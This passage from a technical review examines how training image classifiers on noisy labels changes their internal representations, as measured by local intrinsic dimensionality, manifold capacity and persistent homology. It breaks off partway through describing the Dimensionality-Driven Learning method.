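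| Distance to the 12 same-class neighbours, as a share of the largest | Mean of $\ln(r_i/r_{\max})$ | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.984 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.568 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.324 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.152 | 6.6 |

The estimate triples when the class loosens from 0.2 to 0.6, although the other classes have not moved.

Real neighbours lie at different distances, so suppose instead that the 12 evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball with a radius 0.2 times the largest distance. The estimate, calculated from the average logarithm of distance in that ball, is still about 1.0, and it remains about 1.0 if the ball has twenty dimensions. Widening the ten-dimensional ball to 0.6 times the largest distance raises the estimate to about 2.6. With these numbers, the estimate depends little on the dimension within the class and strongly on how tightly the class clusters compared with the gaps around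 it.

This offers another explanation of the 2018 curves. LID could fall early in training because the network gathers each class into a cluster, and rise later because memorizing wrong labels loosens the clusters. Nguyen and colleagues observed such loosening in test images, and saw similar trends when they widened the penultimate layer or trained on more than two classes. Luo and colleagues obtained low LID with their penalty on sensitive outputs, which also fits this explanation because they expected the penalty to tighten the clusters.

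The explanation works less well for CIFAR-100, where Ma and colleagues saw similar trends even though nearly all the neighbours came from other classes. Loosening clusters also cannot account for every rise, because Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates rose across layers even within single classes.

### Telling the explanations apart

It would help to estimate LID on a larger sample. The full CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so if the classes are well separated, a picture's 20 nearest neighbours can all come from the same class. If LID still rose in the full set, that would be better evidence of a change in local shape, whereas if the rise disappeared, class borders in the small batches would be the more likely cause.

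The sample size would have to stay the same at every epoch, because the estimate depends on it. In tests by Binnie and colleagues, maximum-likelihood estimation needed 2,500 to 5,000 points to do as well as some other methods with 625 or 1,250, even below six dimensions. Other kinds of estimator can have the same problem. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the participation ratio, which measures dimension from how evenly the variance is spread, is highly biased in small samples, and they proposed a correction.

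Researchers could also draw each batch of 128 from a single class, which would remove the borders without much extra computation. For corrupted training pictures, they would have to say whether "class" meant the true class or the assigned label, since the two groupings could give different results. Classes are also likely to differ in dimension for reasons unrelated to noise. When Doimo estimated the dimension at ResNet152's output for 895 ImageNet classes with 1,300 training pictures each, the values ranged from 13 to 29 and averaged 19. These values correlated very little with the network's accuracy on each class.

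Varying $k$, the number of neighbours, provides another check. If the classes are separated, a point's 5 nearest neighbours in a mixed batch will usually all belong to one class, but its 20 nearest will not. A rise in estimated dimension at $k=20$ but not at $k=5$ would therefore suggest that class borders caused it.

Small values of $k$ make individual estimates noisier. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the variance of the standard maximum-likelihood estimate as roughly $d^2/(k-3)$. In ten dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore about 7 at $k=5$ and 2.4 at $k=20$. Averaging over many pictures reduces this noise, but an ordinary average is biased upward. For evenly spread points, the formula that Ma and colleagues use gives an average estimate $k/(k-2)$ times the true dimension, which is 11% too high at $k=20$ and 67% too high at $k=5$. Binnie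 and colleagues found that the harmonic mean, the inverse of the average inverse, worked much better for small $k$. Because the choice of $k$ and the type of average affect the height of the curves, it would make more sense to compare when the curves turn than how high they are.

Ma and colleagues tested their training method, which responds when LID starts to rise, with different values of $k$ and different numbers of batches on CIFAR-10 at several noise rates. They found it relatively insensitive to both settings and saw similar behaviour on the other three datasets. This is good evidence that the method does not need a carefully chosen $k$, but it does not show that LID measures the same thing at every $k$. The method compares LID with its earlier values, so multiplying the whole curve by a constant has no effect. They varied the number of batches rather than their size, and averaging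 over more batches of 128 makes the estimate steadier but does not bring the neighbours any closer.

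## How fitting random labels changes the geometry of each class

LID is computed without labels, so it could rise because the shape of each class changes or because the classes move relative to one another. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) measured the classes themselves, layer by layer, in networks that had memorized random labels. Its main result is that as a network memorizes, the dimension of each group of pictures that share an assigned label falls in the last layers, which seems to be the opposite of the 2018 result.

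### The same pictures in two groupings

Stephenson and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on CIFAR-100 after giving half of the training images random labels. They stopped when training accuracy passed 99%, or after 1,000 epochs. They say they used no regularization, although their specification of VGG-16 includes dropout. They also trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but that network memorized only some of its random labels in 1,000 epochs.

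The random draw could return the true class, so about 49.5% of the labels were wrong. Stephenson and colleagues allowed these matches so that the random labels would carry no information about the true classes.

They then compared four sets of examples:

| Set | Pictures | Label that defines the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Training pictures that kept their labels | True class |
| Permuted | Training pictures with random labels | Assigned label |
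| Restored | The same pictures as in the permuted set | True class |
| Test | Pictures not used in training | True class |

The permuted and restored sets contain the same images, and the network maps each image to the same point in both. Any difference between the sets therefore comes only from how the images are grouped.

### Capacity, radius and dimension of a class

For each set, Stephenson and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of the 100 classes. The 50 representations of one class at a given layer form a cloud of points, which they call a manifold.

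*Manifold capacity* measures how easily a flat boundary can separate these clouds. Suppose we colour each cloud entirely red or entirely blue, at random. The capacity is the largest number of clouds, per dimension of the layer, for which a flat boundary can usually separate red from blue.

In $N$ dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate about $2N$ randomly coloured points. Capacity is at its lower limit when the 50 points in each cloud have nothing in common, because each point then counts separately towards that total. The boundary can then separate only about $2N/50$ clouds, which is a capacity of 0.04, or about 20 clouds in a layer with 512 units.

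Radius and dimension describe the part of a cloud that matters for the boundary. For each random colouring, the position of the boundary depends on one spot at the edge of the cloud, called the anchor point. Other colourings give other anchor points. *Manifold radius*, $R$, is the typical distance from the cloud's centre to its anchor points, in units of the centre's own distance from the origin. *Manifold dimension* is

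$$D = \big\langle (\vec{t}\cdot\hat{s})^2 \big\rangle .$$

Here $\vec{t}$ is a random vector with normally distributed coordinates that represents the influence of all the other clouds. The vector $\hat{s}$ is the direction from the centre to the resulting anchor point. If the cloud is a line segment, $\hat{s}$ always lies along the same line and the average is 1. If the cloud is a ball in ten dimensions, $\hat{s}$ always lines up with $\vec{t}$ and the average is 10.

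When the class centres lie in random directions, the capacity is close to that of balls with the same $R$ and $D$. If $R\sqrt{D}$ is well above 1, the formula for balls reduces to roughly

$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1+R^2}{1+R^2 D}.$$

With $R=1$ and $D=20$, this gives 0.095. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.18, and halving the radius instead raises it to 0.21. The theory is exact only for infinitely many classes in infinitely many dimensions, the setting where *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) also defines capacity. Stephenson and colleagues found that the theory's predictions agreed with a direct search for the point at which about half of the colourings become separable.

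### Before and after memorization

At the epoch with the best test accuracy, VGG-16 had not yet memorized the random labels. The capacity of the permuted groups was near 0.04 at every layer. The restored groups looked like the test groups, with capacity rising and radius and dimension falling towards the output. So the network was arranging the mislabelled pictures by their true class, even though it was being trained on other labels. It also assigned many of them to their true class.

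By the final epoch, the permuted groups had a much higher capacity from the second-to-last convolutional layer onwards, and their radius and dimension had dropped considerably. In the same layers, the restored groups had a lower capacity than at the best epoch. The network had moved the pictures out of their true classes and regrouped them by assigned label in these layers, while the early layers had hardly changed.

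The change in the dimension of the true-label groups is less clear. The restored and test groups followed similar trends, and differed from the unpermuted groups only after layer 14, where the last block of convolutions begins. Stephenson and colleagues report that the restored groups lost capacity, but do not quantify the change in their dimension. Capacity can fall because of an increase in dimension, but also because of a larger radius or more correlated class centres.

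The same general pattern appeared in ResNet-18, where the change was confined to the last two layers analysed. The pattern was weaker in AlexNet, which also took many more epochs to memorize the labels.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure of dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of a class's variance. They compared networks at the end of training across different label noise rates. When they grouped the training images by true class, the number of components increased with the noise rate. When they grouped the images by assigned label, the number decreased in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but increased in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST.

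The increases do not directly contradict Stephenson and colleagues, because Ketha and Ramaswamy's assigned-label groups also included the correctly labelled pictures. But they show that memorization does not always give assigned-label groups a lower dimension.

### Why LID can rise at the same time

Manifold dimension and LID can behave differently because manifold dimension describes a group of pictures that share a label, however far apart they are, while LID describes the surroundings of one picture, regardless of its neighbours' labels.

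Suppose there are ten classes whose centres are all one unit apart, and every picture has a random label. Each picture starts at the centre of its true class and moves in a straight line to the centre of its assigned class as the network memorizes the labels.

At the start, the true cats are clustered around one centre, while the pictures labelled "cat" are scattered over all ten. By the end, the pictures labelled "cat" are clustered together and the true cats are scattered. The other classes change in the same way. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the same at the start and the end because it doesn't use the labels, and without them the pictures form ten clusters of about equal size both times.

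LID rises and then falls along the way. Halfway through, most pictures are at one of the 45 midpoints between two centres. In a batch of 128, such a picture has only two or three others at the same spot, and the rest of its 20 nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. If pictures at the same spot are 0.2 units apart, the formula Ma and colleagues use gives an LID of about 1 at the start and the end, and about 11 halfway for a picture with two neighbours at the same spot.

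In this example, LID is high when pictures have moved only part of the way, and test pictures may end up there. This would fit the rise Ma and colleagues saw in test pictures, but it is still a conjecture because neither they nor Stephenson and colleagues measured both quantities in the same network.

### Returning one layer to an earlier epoch

If memorization happens mainly in the last layers, it should be possible to undo it by changing only those layers. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on the fully trained VGG-16 by resetting a single layer to its weights from an earlier epoch and leaving the others unchanged.

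When Stephenson and colleagues rewound the final convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, the network reached more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best early-stopped version, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. But the further back they rewound an early layer, the worse the network did.

In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost test accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and rewinding the final layer worked best when it went all the way back to the random starting weights.

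This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows that changing one late layer is enough to remove most of the damage. The method still requires clean data, though, because Stephenson and colleagues used correctly labelled test pictures to see which epoch to return to.

Vanishing gradients do not seem to explain the difference between layers. The gradient determines how each weight changes, and it can shrink as it passes backwards through a network, which would leave the early layers unable to memorize. Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they did not vanish in the early layers and became small only well after the network had memorized the labels. The weights of the early layers also took longer to settle than those of the later layers, even though the early representations changed little.

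Stephenson and colleagues do have an explanation for why memorization comes late in training. For a weight in the last layer that connects unit $\beta$ to class $\alpha$, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

$$-\big\langle P_L(\alpha\mid x)\,\big(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta\big)\big\rangle ,$$

where $P_L(\alpha\mid x)$ is 1 if picture $x$ has the label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average over all pictures. The other part of the gradient is close to zero at first, because an untrained network gives every class about the same probability.

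Correctly labelled pictures of cats share features, so they tend to push the unit's activation away from its average in the same direction, and their contributions add up. Pictures randomly labelled "cat" come from all classes, so their contributions mostly cancel, and the remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset's size. The network therefore learns from the correct labels first.

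The argument relies on correct labels being correlated with simple features of the input. When the task is addition modulo 113, each number occurs equally often with every answer, so the contributions of correct labels would cancel too. That may help explain why Liu and Lu's networks fitted noisy labels first in modular arithmetic, but not why they did the same on MNIST. The argument also doesn't explain why memorization happens mostly in the last layers, which Stephenson and colleagues leave as an open question.

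### A peak in dimension at intermediate model sizes

Stephenson and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% random labels. As the networks got wider, test error fell, then rose, then fell again, a pattern known as *double descent*. In double descent, test error usually peaks at about the size where a network is just large enough to fit all its training labels.

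At the end of training, the manifold dimension of the test images followed the same course and peaked in the region where test error peaked. The radius and the correlation between class centres had no such peak.

This is their clearest evidence that the dimension of true-label groups can rise when a network fits noise. They measured it on test images, as Ma and colleagues did with LID, but they compared networks of different widths, not one network at different epochs. Width can affect dimension in other ways. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that a wider layer lets a class have more dimensions but also gives the classes more room, so the network can separate them without spreading each one over as many dimensions.

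Dimension falls after the peak even though very wide networks also fit the wrong labels. These networks may lose little accuracy by doing so. A low dimension at the end of training therefore does not rule out memorization.

### Which layer to monitor

Ma and colleagues measured LID at the penultimate layer. This makes sense for networks like VGG-16, where memorization reorganizes the last few layers, but it may not work for every network.

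Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared representations by checking whether pictures that are neighbours in one are also neighbours in another. For each of $N$ pictures, they found its nearest neighbour in representation $A$, then looked up that neighbour's rank by distance in representation $B$, with 0 for the nearest. Their measure, the *information imbalance*, is the average rank multiplied by a constant:

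$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A=0\big\rangle .$$

The measure is 0 if every picture's nearest neighbour in one representation is also its nearest in the other, and about 1 if the two representations are unrelated. Umar and colleagues used 2,000 test pictures, so an average rank of 100 would give 0.1.

The experiments used fully connected networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images, and convolutional networks with four stages, trained on CIFAR-10. Both sets of experiments varied the network width and the noise rate. As width increased, the last hidden layer of a network trained on moderately noisy labels more closely matched that of one trained on clean labels, and the imbalance between the two fell towards zero.

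The results were different at the *pre-softmax layer*, which holds the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Umar and colleagues trained networks on the same noisy labels from different random starting weights. Even very wide networks differed in which test pictures were neighbours at this layer, and the difference depended on the noise rate. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) describes a related effect with random labels, in which networks that fit the same labels perfectly still differ substantially on new pictures.

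High levels of label noise can damage the hidden layer. Umar and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with all the labels made random, then trained a new classifier on its hidden layer using correct labels. This classifier did worse than one trained on a hidden layer with random, untrained weights.

A small imbalance also doesn't guarantee that LID is unchanged, because the imbalance depends only on the ranks of the distances. If we replaced every distance with its square root, the ranks would stay the same, but the LID estimate would double.

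Still, these results suggest that LID at the penultimate layer of a very wide, simple network might barely respond to memorization. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, provide more direct evidence, because they looked at the training pictures with random labels. They took each such picture's nearest neighbours among the clean training pictures at the penultimate layer, and checked whether most of them belonged to its true class. They did this with noise rates of 10% and 20%, in networks wide enough to fit the wrong labels:

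| Network | Dataset | Share of noisy pictures placed with their true class |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | MNIST | Nearly 100% |
| Simple convolutional | CIFAR-10 | About 60% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | About 0% |

The wide ResNet-18s had instead grouped the mislabeled images with their assigned classes. So two networks can memorize the same kind of noise even if one keeps its penultimate layer arranged mostly by true class and the other rearranges that layer completely.

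Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found a similar divide in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They replaced only the weights that produce the class scores with one direction per class, calculated from the last hidden layer and the noisy labels. Late in training, this immediately improved test accuracy in most of their networks, so the last hidden layer must still have contained information about the true classes that the original output weights were not using. The main exception was again ResNet-18, where the change often reduced accuracy at low noise rates.

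It therefore makes sense to monitor intrinsic dimension in both the penultimate layer and the class scores. The scores have only one coordinate per class, though, so their intrinsic dimension has less room to rise.

An early layer could serve as a control, because the early layers of VGG-16 hardly changed during memorization. A rise in estimated dimension at every layer would therefore suggest a cause other than memorization. In a shallow network, the control would have to be very close to the input. When Stephenson and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected network on artificial data, the permuted groups were already becoming easier to separate after the second layer.

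Measuring the dimension of each assigned-label group is a poor substitute for monitoring LID. In a deep network, that dimension falls as the network learns the true classes and can fall further as it memorizes the wrong labels, so either process could explain a fall. Detecting whether images of the same true class move apart requires some images whose labels are known to be correct.

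## Comparing clean and corrupted examples inside one network

Testing the 2018 explanation requires measuring corrupted and clean training images separately. Sun and colleagues did this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used persistent homology, which measures the loops in a cloud of points rather than its dimension, but they also estimated the dimension with local PCA.

### How persistent homology measures loops

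We can join every pair of points in a set that are closer together than some threshold, and fill in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to one another. As we raise the threshold from zero, the points merge into larger pieces, and the links may close into a loop around an empty middle. At a higher threshold, triangles cover the middle and the loop disappears. The loop's lifetime is the threshold at which it disappears minus the threshold at which it formed.

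The corners of a square with sides of 1 form a loop at distance 1. The loop disappears at 1.41, when the diagonals join opposite corners, so its lifetime is 0.41. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop that lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, a lifetime of 1.21.

Sun and colleagues add up the lifetimes of the loops among 300 points, usually ignoring loops with lifetimes under 1% of the longest, and call the sum "persistence". High persistence does not imply high dimension. A one-dimensional circle has a long-lived loop, while a two-dimensional filled disc has only short-lived loops around small gaps between the sampled points. Doubling every distance doubles persistence without changing the dimension.

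Lifetimes can reveal a dimension only through how their total grows with sample size. Jaquette and Schweinhart (2019) explain in *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology* that the total for $n$ points from a regular $d$-dimensional shape should grow in proportion to $n^{(d-1)/d}$ once $n$ is large. Four times as many points would double the total in two dimensions and multiply it by about 2.5 in three. In a small vision transformer that Sun and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, average persistence was 32.1 with 300 points and 118.8 with 1,000. It grew faster than the number of points, which the formula does not allow for any $d$, so totals from samples this small cannot be converted into a dimension.

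### Corrupted pictures differ before the network predicts their wrong labels

For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues followed a fixed set of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with eight random seeds at each noise setting. They relabelled a chosen fraction of the training data uniformly at random across all ten classes, and counted an image as corrupted only if its label had changed. They compared clean and corrupted subsets of equal size because persistence depends on the number of points. Both subsets' representations came from the same network, so differences between training runs cannot explain the result.

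At epoch 10, the clean and corrupted subsets did not differ detectably in persistence. At epoch 50, the corrupted subsets had 1.29 and 1.37 times the persistence of the clean ones. Yet the network predicted the assigned wrong label for only 7–11% of the corrupted images and the original class for most of them.

A network that had memorized nothing would still sometimes predict the assigned wrong label by chance. Under symmetric noise with ten classes, about one mistake in nine would match that label. In one of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with half the labels selected for relabelling, the final test accuracy was 74%. If the network had the same 26% error rate on the corrupted pictures, it would match about 3% of the wrong labels by chance. The observed 7–11% therefore suggests that the network had memorized some of the wrong labels, but not most of them.

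The pictures the network has already memorized may produce the whole difference. They sit in or near other classes, and a few of them could create large loops. Recomputing persistence without them would show how much of the difference remains.

Another possibility is that the wrong labels had moved many representations without yet changing the predictions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains why a wrong label has more influence as training goes on. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the gradient for the cat score has size 0.1 when the picture is labelled "cat" and 0.9 when it is labelled "dog". Training raises the cat score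 in the first case and lowers it in the second. As the network gets better at recognizing the true classes, the gradients from clean pictures shrink and those from corrupted pictures grow.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, then memorized their wrong labels. They proved that the same switch happens in a linear classifier with two classes. A change in the shape of the representations at an intermediate stage of the network could be an early sign of it.

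But the difference could also arise because the *clean* pictures changed. Training pulls a correctly labelled cat towards the other cats, while a mislabelled cat may stay where an unseen cat would be, in a looser cloud than the clean training pictures. If a matched set of test pictures had the same persistence as the corrupted pictures, the network's tight fit to the clean pictures would be enough to explain the difference, even if the wrong labels had not moved the corrupted pictures.

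Whether to call the signal memorization also depends on the definition. Most of these pictures had not been memorized under the definition based on predictions, but a picture can be partly memorized by the distance-based measure of Nguyen and colleagues while its prediction is still correct. The epoch-50 difference is not a count of memorized labels under either definition, because persistence measures neither distance from the true class nor agreement with the wrong label.

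### Rescaling and the Gaussian comparison

Persistence grows with the scale of the cloud, so a difference between the clean and corrupted subsets could simply reflect larger activations in one of them. Sun and colleagues checked this by putting the clouds on a common scale, and the difference remained. LID does not depend on scale, so it would not need this correction.

They also compared networks trained at different noise rates, using the total lifetimes of loops and of separate pieces (a piece's lifetime is the threshold at which it merges with another). If noise changed only the size of the cloud, both totals would change by the same factor, and a log-log plot of one against the other would have a slope of 1. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at epoch 50, the slope was 1.58 (95% interval 1.06 to 2.05). Across four image-classification set-ups and 14 checkpoints, the slope differed significantly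 from 1 in 52 of 56 cases. Without the networks trained on fully random labels, that number fell to 19, partly because each slope was then estimated from fewer runs.

As a stricter test of whether the loops reveal anything beyond the position and spread of each class, Sun and colleagues replaced the pictures of each true class with random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same centre, variances and correlations. Such a distribution forms a smooth cloud with no holes. They repeated this ten times for each subset and subtracted the persistence of the Gaussian points from that of the real pictures. The remainder did not differ detectably between clean and corrupted pictures.

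So there is no good evidence that wrong labels create folds or holes in the representations. The whole difference could come from classes that spread out, overlap more or vary more evenly across directions. If anything, this makes the result more relevant to dimension, because Schulte and Rügamer found that nearest-neighbour estimates vary with how evenly the variance is spread.

### When noisy training overtakes clean training

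Sun and colleagues also compared whole training runs, one with clean labels and one with noisy labels. In their image experiments, noisy training usually gave lower persistence at first. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, persistence fell more during clean training than during noisy training, so the noisy curve eventually rose above the clean one. The table gives the checkpoint where the curves crossed under five distance measures.

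| Distance between representations | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | FashionMNIST, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | Epoch 30 | Epoch 30 | Never | Never |
| Each vector scaled to length 1 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Never | Never |
| Cosine (angle only) | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Never | Never |
| Whole cloud scaled to a common size | Epoch 20 | Never | Never | Never |
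| Each coordinate standardized | Epoch 20 | Never | Never | Never |

On MNIST, the crossing disappears when the whole point cloud is scaled to a fixed size, so the crossing in ordinary distance may come from a change in scale. On CIFAR-100, persistence fell in both runs between epochs 10 and 50, but with vectors scaled to length 1, it fell to 84% of its earlier value under clean training and to 43% under noise. A crossing would require the larger fall under clean training.

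Changing the depth of the network removed the crossing on CIFAR-10. When Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on clean labels, persistence stayed high, and they predicted before any noisy training that no crossing would occur. All six noisy runs stayed below the clean average at every checkpoint. At epoch 50, average persistence was 31.7 with clean labels, 18.6 with a quarter of the labels selected for relabelling, and 16.4 with half selected.

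Practitioners could not use the crossing directly, because finding it requires a clean run for comparison. The crossing also does not mark when the network memorizes the noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 it came at epoch 20 or 30, but in the separate measurements at epoch 50, the network still predicted the original class for most pictures with corrupted labels.

### Loops in networks that do memorize

In *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied networks that eventually memorized about 99.9% of their wrong labels. They built graphs from test representations and points interpolated between them, then counted loops within a class separately from loops that connect classes.

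Their best evidence comes from an intervention in which they first trained networks on SVHN without any loss on the corrupted pictures, so that the networks memorized almost none of them. They then let the networks train on the corrupted pictures too. In three seeds, the number of loops connecting classes rose from 90 to 221, from 91 to 254 and from 111 to 219. These increases are much larger than the 15–30% changes that random sampling can cause.

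Over a full training run, the count first fell and then rose, much like LID in the 2018 experiment. In one VGG network trained on SVHN with 40% noise, it fell from 125 to 26 by epoch 75 and rose to 181 by epoch 175. On CIFAR-10, it reached a low of between 74 and 96 and ended between 198 and 225, compared with 48 after training on clean labels. The SVHN count had fallen again to 81 by epoch 300, when the network had memorized about 99% of the wrong labels, so the count does not consistently track how much a network has memorized.

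In tests on artificial data, the count was 157 when the classes had the same centre and 34 when they were far apart, but it did not rise when crescent-shaped classes interlocked without mixing. Zhang, Liu and Wang conclude from these tests that the count measures how mixed the labels are in each neighbourhood. The count within classes did not help detect memorization. It was about 30 for trained networks, untrained networks and pure Gaussian noise, and in one SVHN setting it ranged from 16 to 26 depending only on how often they paused training to evaluate the network.

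This fits the Gaussian comparison, which preserves the overlap between classes and also accounts for the signal. It strengthens the suspicion that LID rises in mixed batches of 128 because classes begin to overlap. Neither group calculated LID on the same representations, so the link is still untested.

### Local dimension and the size of the activations

The local PCA estimates of Sun and colleagues are a more direct measure of dimension. They rose with the noise rate, and the rank correlation was 0.946 at both epoch 25 and epoch 50, excluding the fully random labels. A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities put the runs in the same order. Ties between runs with the same noise rate keep the coefficient below 1 even when the order is perfect, so 0.946 is close to the highest possible value.

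This result supports the association between noisy labels and higher local dimension, using an estimator that works differently from LID. But it compares networks trained at different noise rates, so it does not show that the dimension of a single network starts to rise when memorization starts. The correlation at epoch 25 could be strong even if the dimension had been falling in every network.

The activation norm, a much simpler measurement than persistence, estimated the noise rate better. It is the length of a picture's representation vector, which Sun and colleagues averaged over many pictures at epoch 10. In each of five set-ups, they fitted a straight line from this average to the noise rate, and did the same for persistence. The table gives the mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in noise rate that the line accounts for.

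| Measurement at epoch 10 | Mean $R^2$, all runs | Mean $R^2$, without fully random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation norm | 0.936 | 0.892 |
| Persistence | 0.908 | 0.729 |

The $R^2$ values come from the runs used to fit the lines, so they do not show how well either measurement would predict the noise in a new run. Still, the comparison makes any elaborate geometric signal harder to justify. Computing the average norm requires no neighbours, loops or dimension estimates, and LID discards information about the norm.

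Removing differences in scale sometimes works better. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, Sun and colleagues raised the correlation between persistence and the share of wrong labels from 0.30 to 0.94 by scaling every vector to length 1.

Each set-up also needs its own calibration. In a language model trained to classify news articles, selecting half the labels for relabelling raised persistence at epoch 10 from 18.1 with clean labels to 53.1. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the same change lowered it from 130.5 to 62.5. Label smoothing also roughly halved persistence in ResNet-18 at epoch 50, from 357 to 174, while test accuracy barely changed.

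### Estimating noise, dating memorization and finding wrong labels

A dataset's noise level is a single number, and estimating it does not require memorization. It is often easier to estimate before memorization starts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10N pictures, of which 39.4% had wrong labels. After two epochs, the network's prediction differed from the label on 39.5% of the pictures. After 40 epochs, it differed on 0.6%, because the network had fitted the wrong labels.

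Umar and colleagues found a mismatch between the class scores of networks trained from different starting weights, and they propose it as another estimate that needs no correct labels. Like the activation norm, this mismatch could indicate how much noise there is without showing when either network began to memorize it.

Dating memorization means finding the epoch at which a network starts to predict the wrong labels it was given. A signal for this has to change at the right time within a single run, so researchers have to check it against the memorized fraction at each epoch. The correlations and $R^2$ values above come from comparing different runs at a fixed epoch, so they cannot provide that check. The turning point in LID is claimed to date memorization, but a measurement could rank datasets by noise very well without having a turning point.

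Finding wrong labels requires a decision about each picture. A group of corrupted pictures can have 1.3 times the persistence of a clean group, but that ratio doesn't show which pictures are responsible. Measurements on single examples can also be ambiguous. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a network's predictions stay uncertain for mislabelled medical images during training, but can be just as uncertain for difficult images with correct labels.

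Good counting does not imply good finding. Li and colleagues express the relation as

$$\text{estimated noise rate} = \text{true noise rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}},$$

where recall is the share of wrong labels that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are really wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method flags 200, only half of them correctly. Recall and precision are both 0.5, so the estimated noise rate is exactly right, although the method has missed 100 wrong labels and flagged 100 correct ones.

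Li and colleagues' method compares the pattern of weight changes a picture would cause under its given label with the typical pattern for each class. In the fully trained network on CIFAR-10N, it flagged only 28.9% of the pictures, although 39.4% were mislabeled. Of the pictures it flagged, 97% were in fact mislabeled.

That method also shows why finding wrong labels is different from detecting when a network memorizes them. It ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one with probability 0.992 after two epochs and 0.965 after 40, when the network had memorized 99% of the wrong labels. Because the method worked well both before and after memorization, its success can't be used to determine which stage the network had reached.

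## Dimensionality-Driven Learning, which changes the training labels at the turning point

Ma and colleagues turned their observation into a training method called Dimensionality-Driven Learning, or D2L. They estimate LID after every epoch. When it begins to rise, they return the network to its weights from one epoch earlier and continue training with new targets, each a blend of the label in the dataset and the network's current prediction.

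Unlike early stopping, D2L continues training past the turning point. The blend gives the dataset's label the same weight for every training picture, so D2L doesn't judge individual labels. Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner (2024) make this point in *CoLafier*, describing LID in D2L as a global indicator of how a network is learning.

### Finding the turning point

After each epoch, Ma and colleagues average LID over 10 random batches of 128 training pictures. This requires computing about 81,000 distances, whereas comparing all pairs of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 would require 1.25 billion. Estimating LID therefore takes only 1–2% as much time as training.

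These batches come from the training set, so at a 40% noise rate about 51 of the 128 pictures in each batch have wrong labels. LID may therefore reach its turning point at a different epoch here than in the original curves, which came from test pictures.

In D2L, training has reached a turning point when the latest LID score is more than two standard deviations above the mean of the previous $w$ scores. For example, if $w$ is 5 and the previous scores are 6.0, 5.8, 5.7, 5.6 and 5.6, their mean is 5.74 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the threshold is about 6.04. LID would have to rise by about 8% in one epoch to cross it.

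A steep fall just before the turn raises both the mean and the standard deviation. All three sets of scores below end at 5.6, but the thresholds are very different.

| Last five LID scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6, 5.7, 5.6, 5.5, 5.6 | 5.60 | 0.06 | 5.73 |
| 6.0, 5.8, 5.7, 5.6, 5.6 | 5.74 | 0.15 | 6.04 |
| 9.0, 7.5, 6.5, 5.9, 5.6 | 6.90 | 1.23 | 9.37 |

The threshold comes down again as the high scores drop out of the window, so a steep fall in the scores delays the flag but does not rule it out. A shorter window would react sooner but raise more false alarms. With $w=1$ the standard deviation is zero, so any increase counts as a turning point.

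Ma and colleagues go back one epoch because they say the flagged epoch can be regarded as the first one with overfitting. But the flag can come after LID has already started to rise. If LID falls by 0.2 per epoch from 6.0 to 5.2 and then climbs at the same rate, a five-epoch window flags the turning point only when LID reaches 5.8, three epochs after the minimum. Going back one epoch restores the weights from when LID was 5.6, so the network keeps the effects of two epochs in which LID was rising.

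### Blending the label with the prediction

Until the flag, D2L is the same as ordinary training with cross-entropy. After it, the target for each picture in epoch $i$ is

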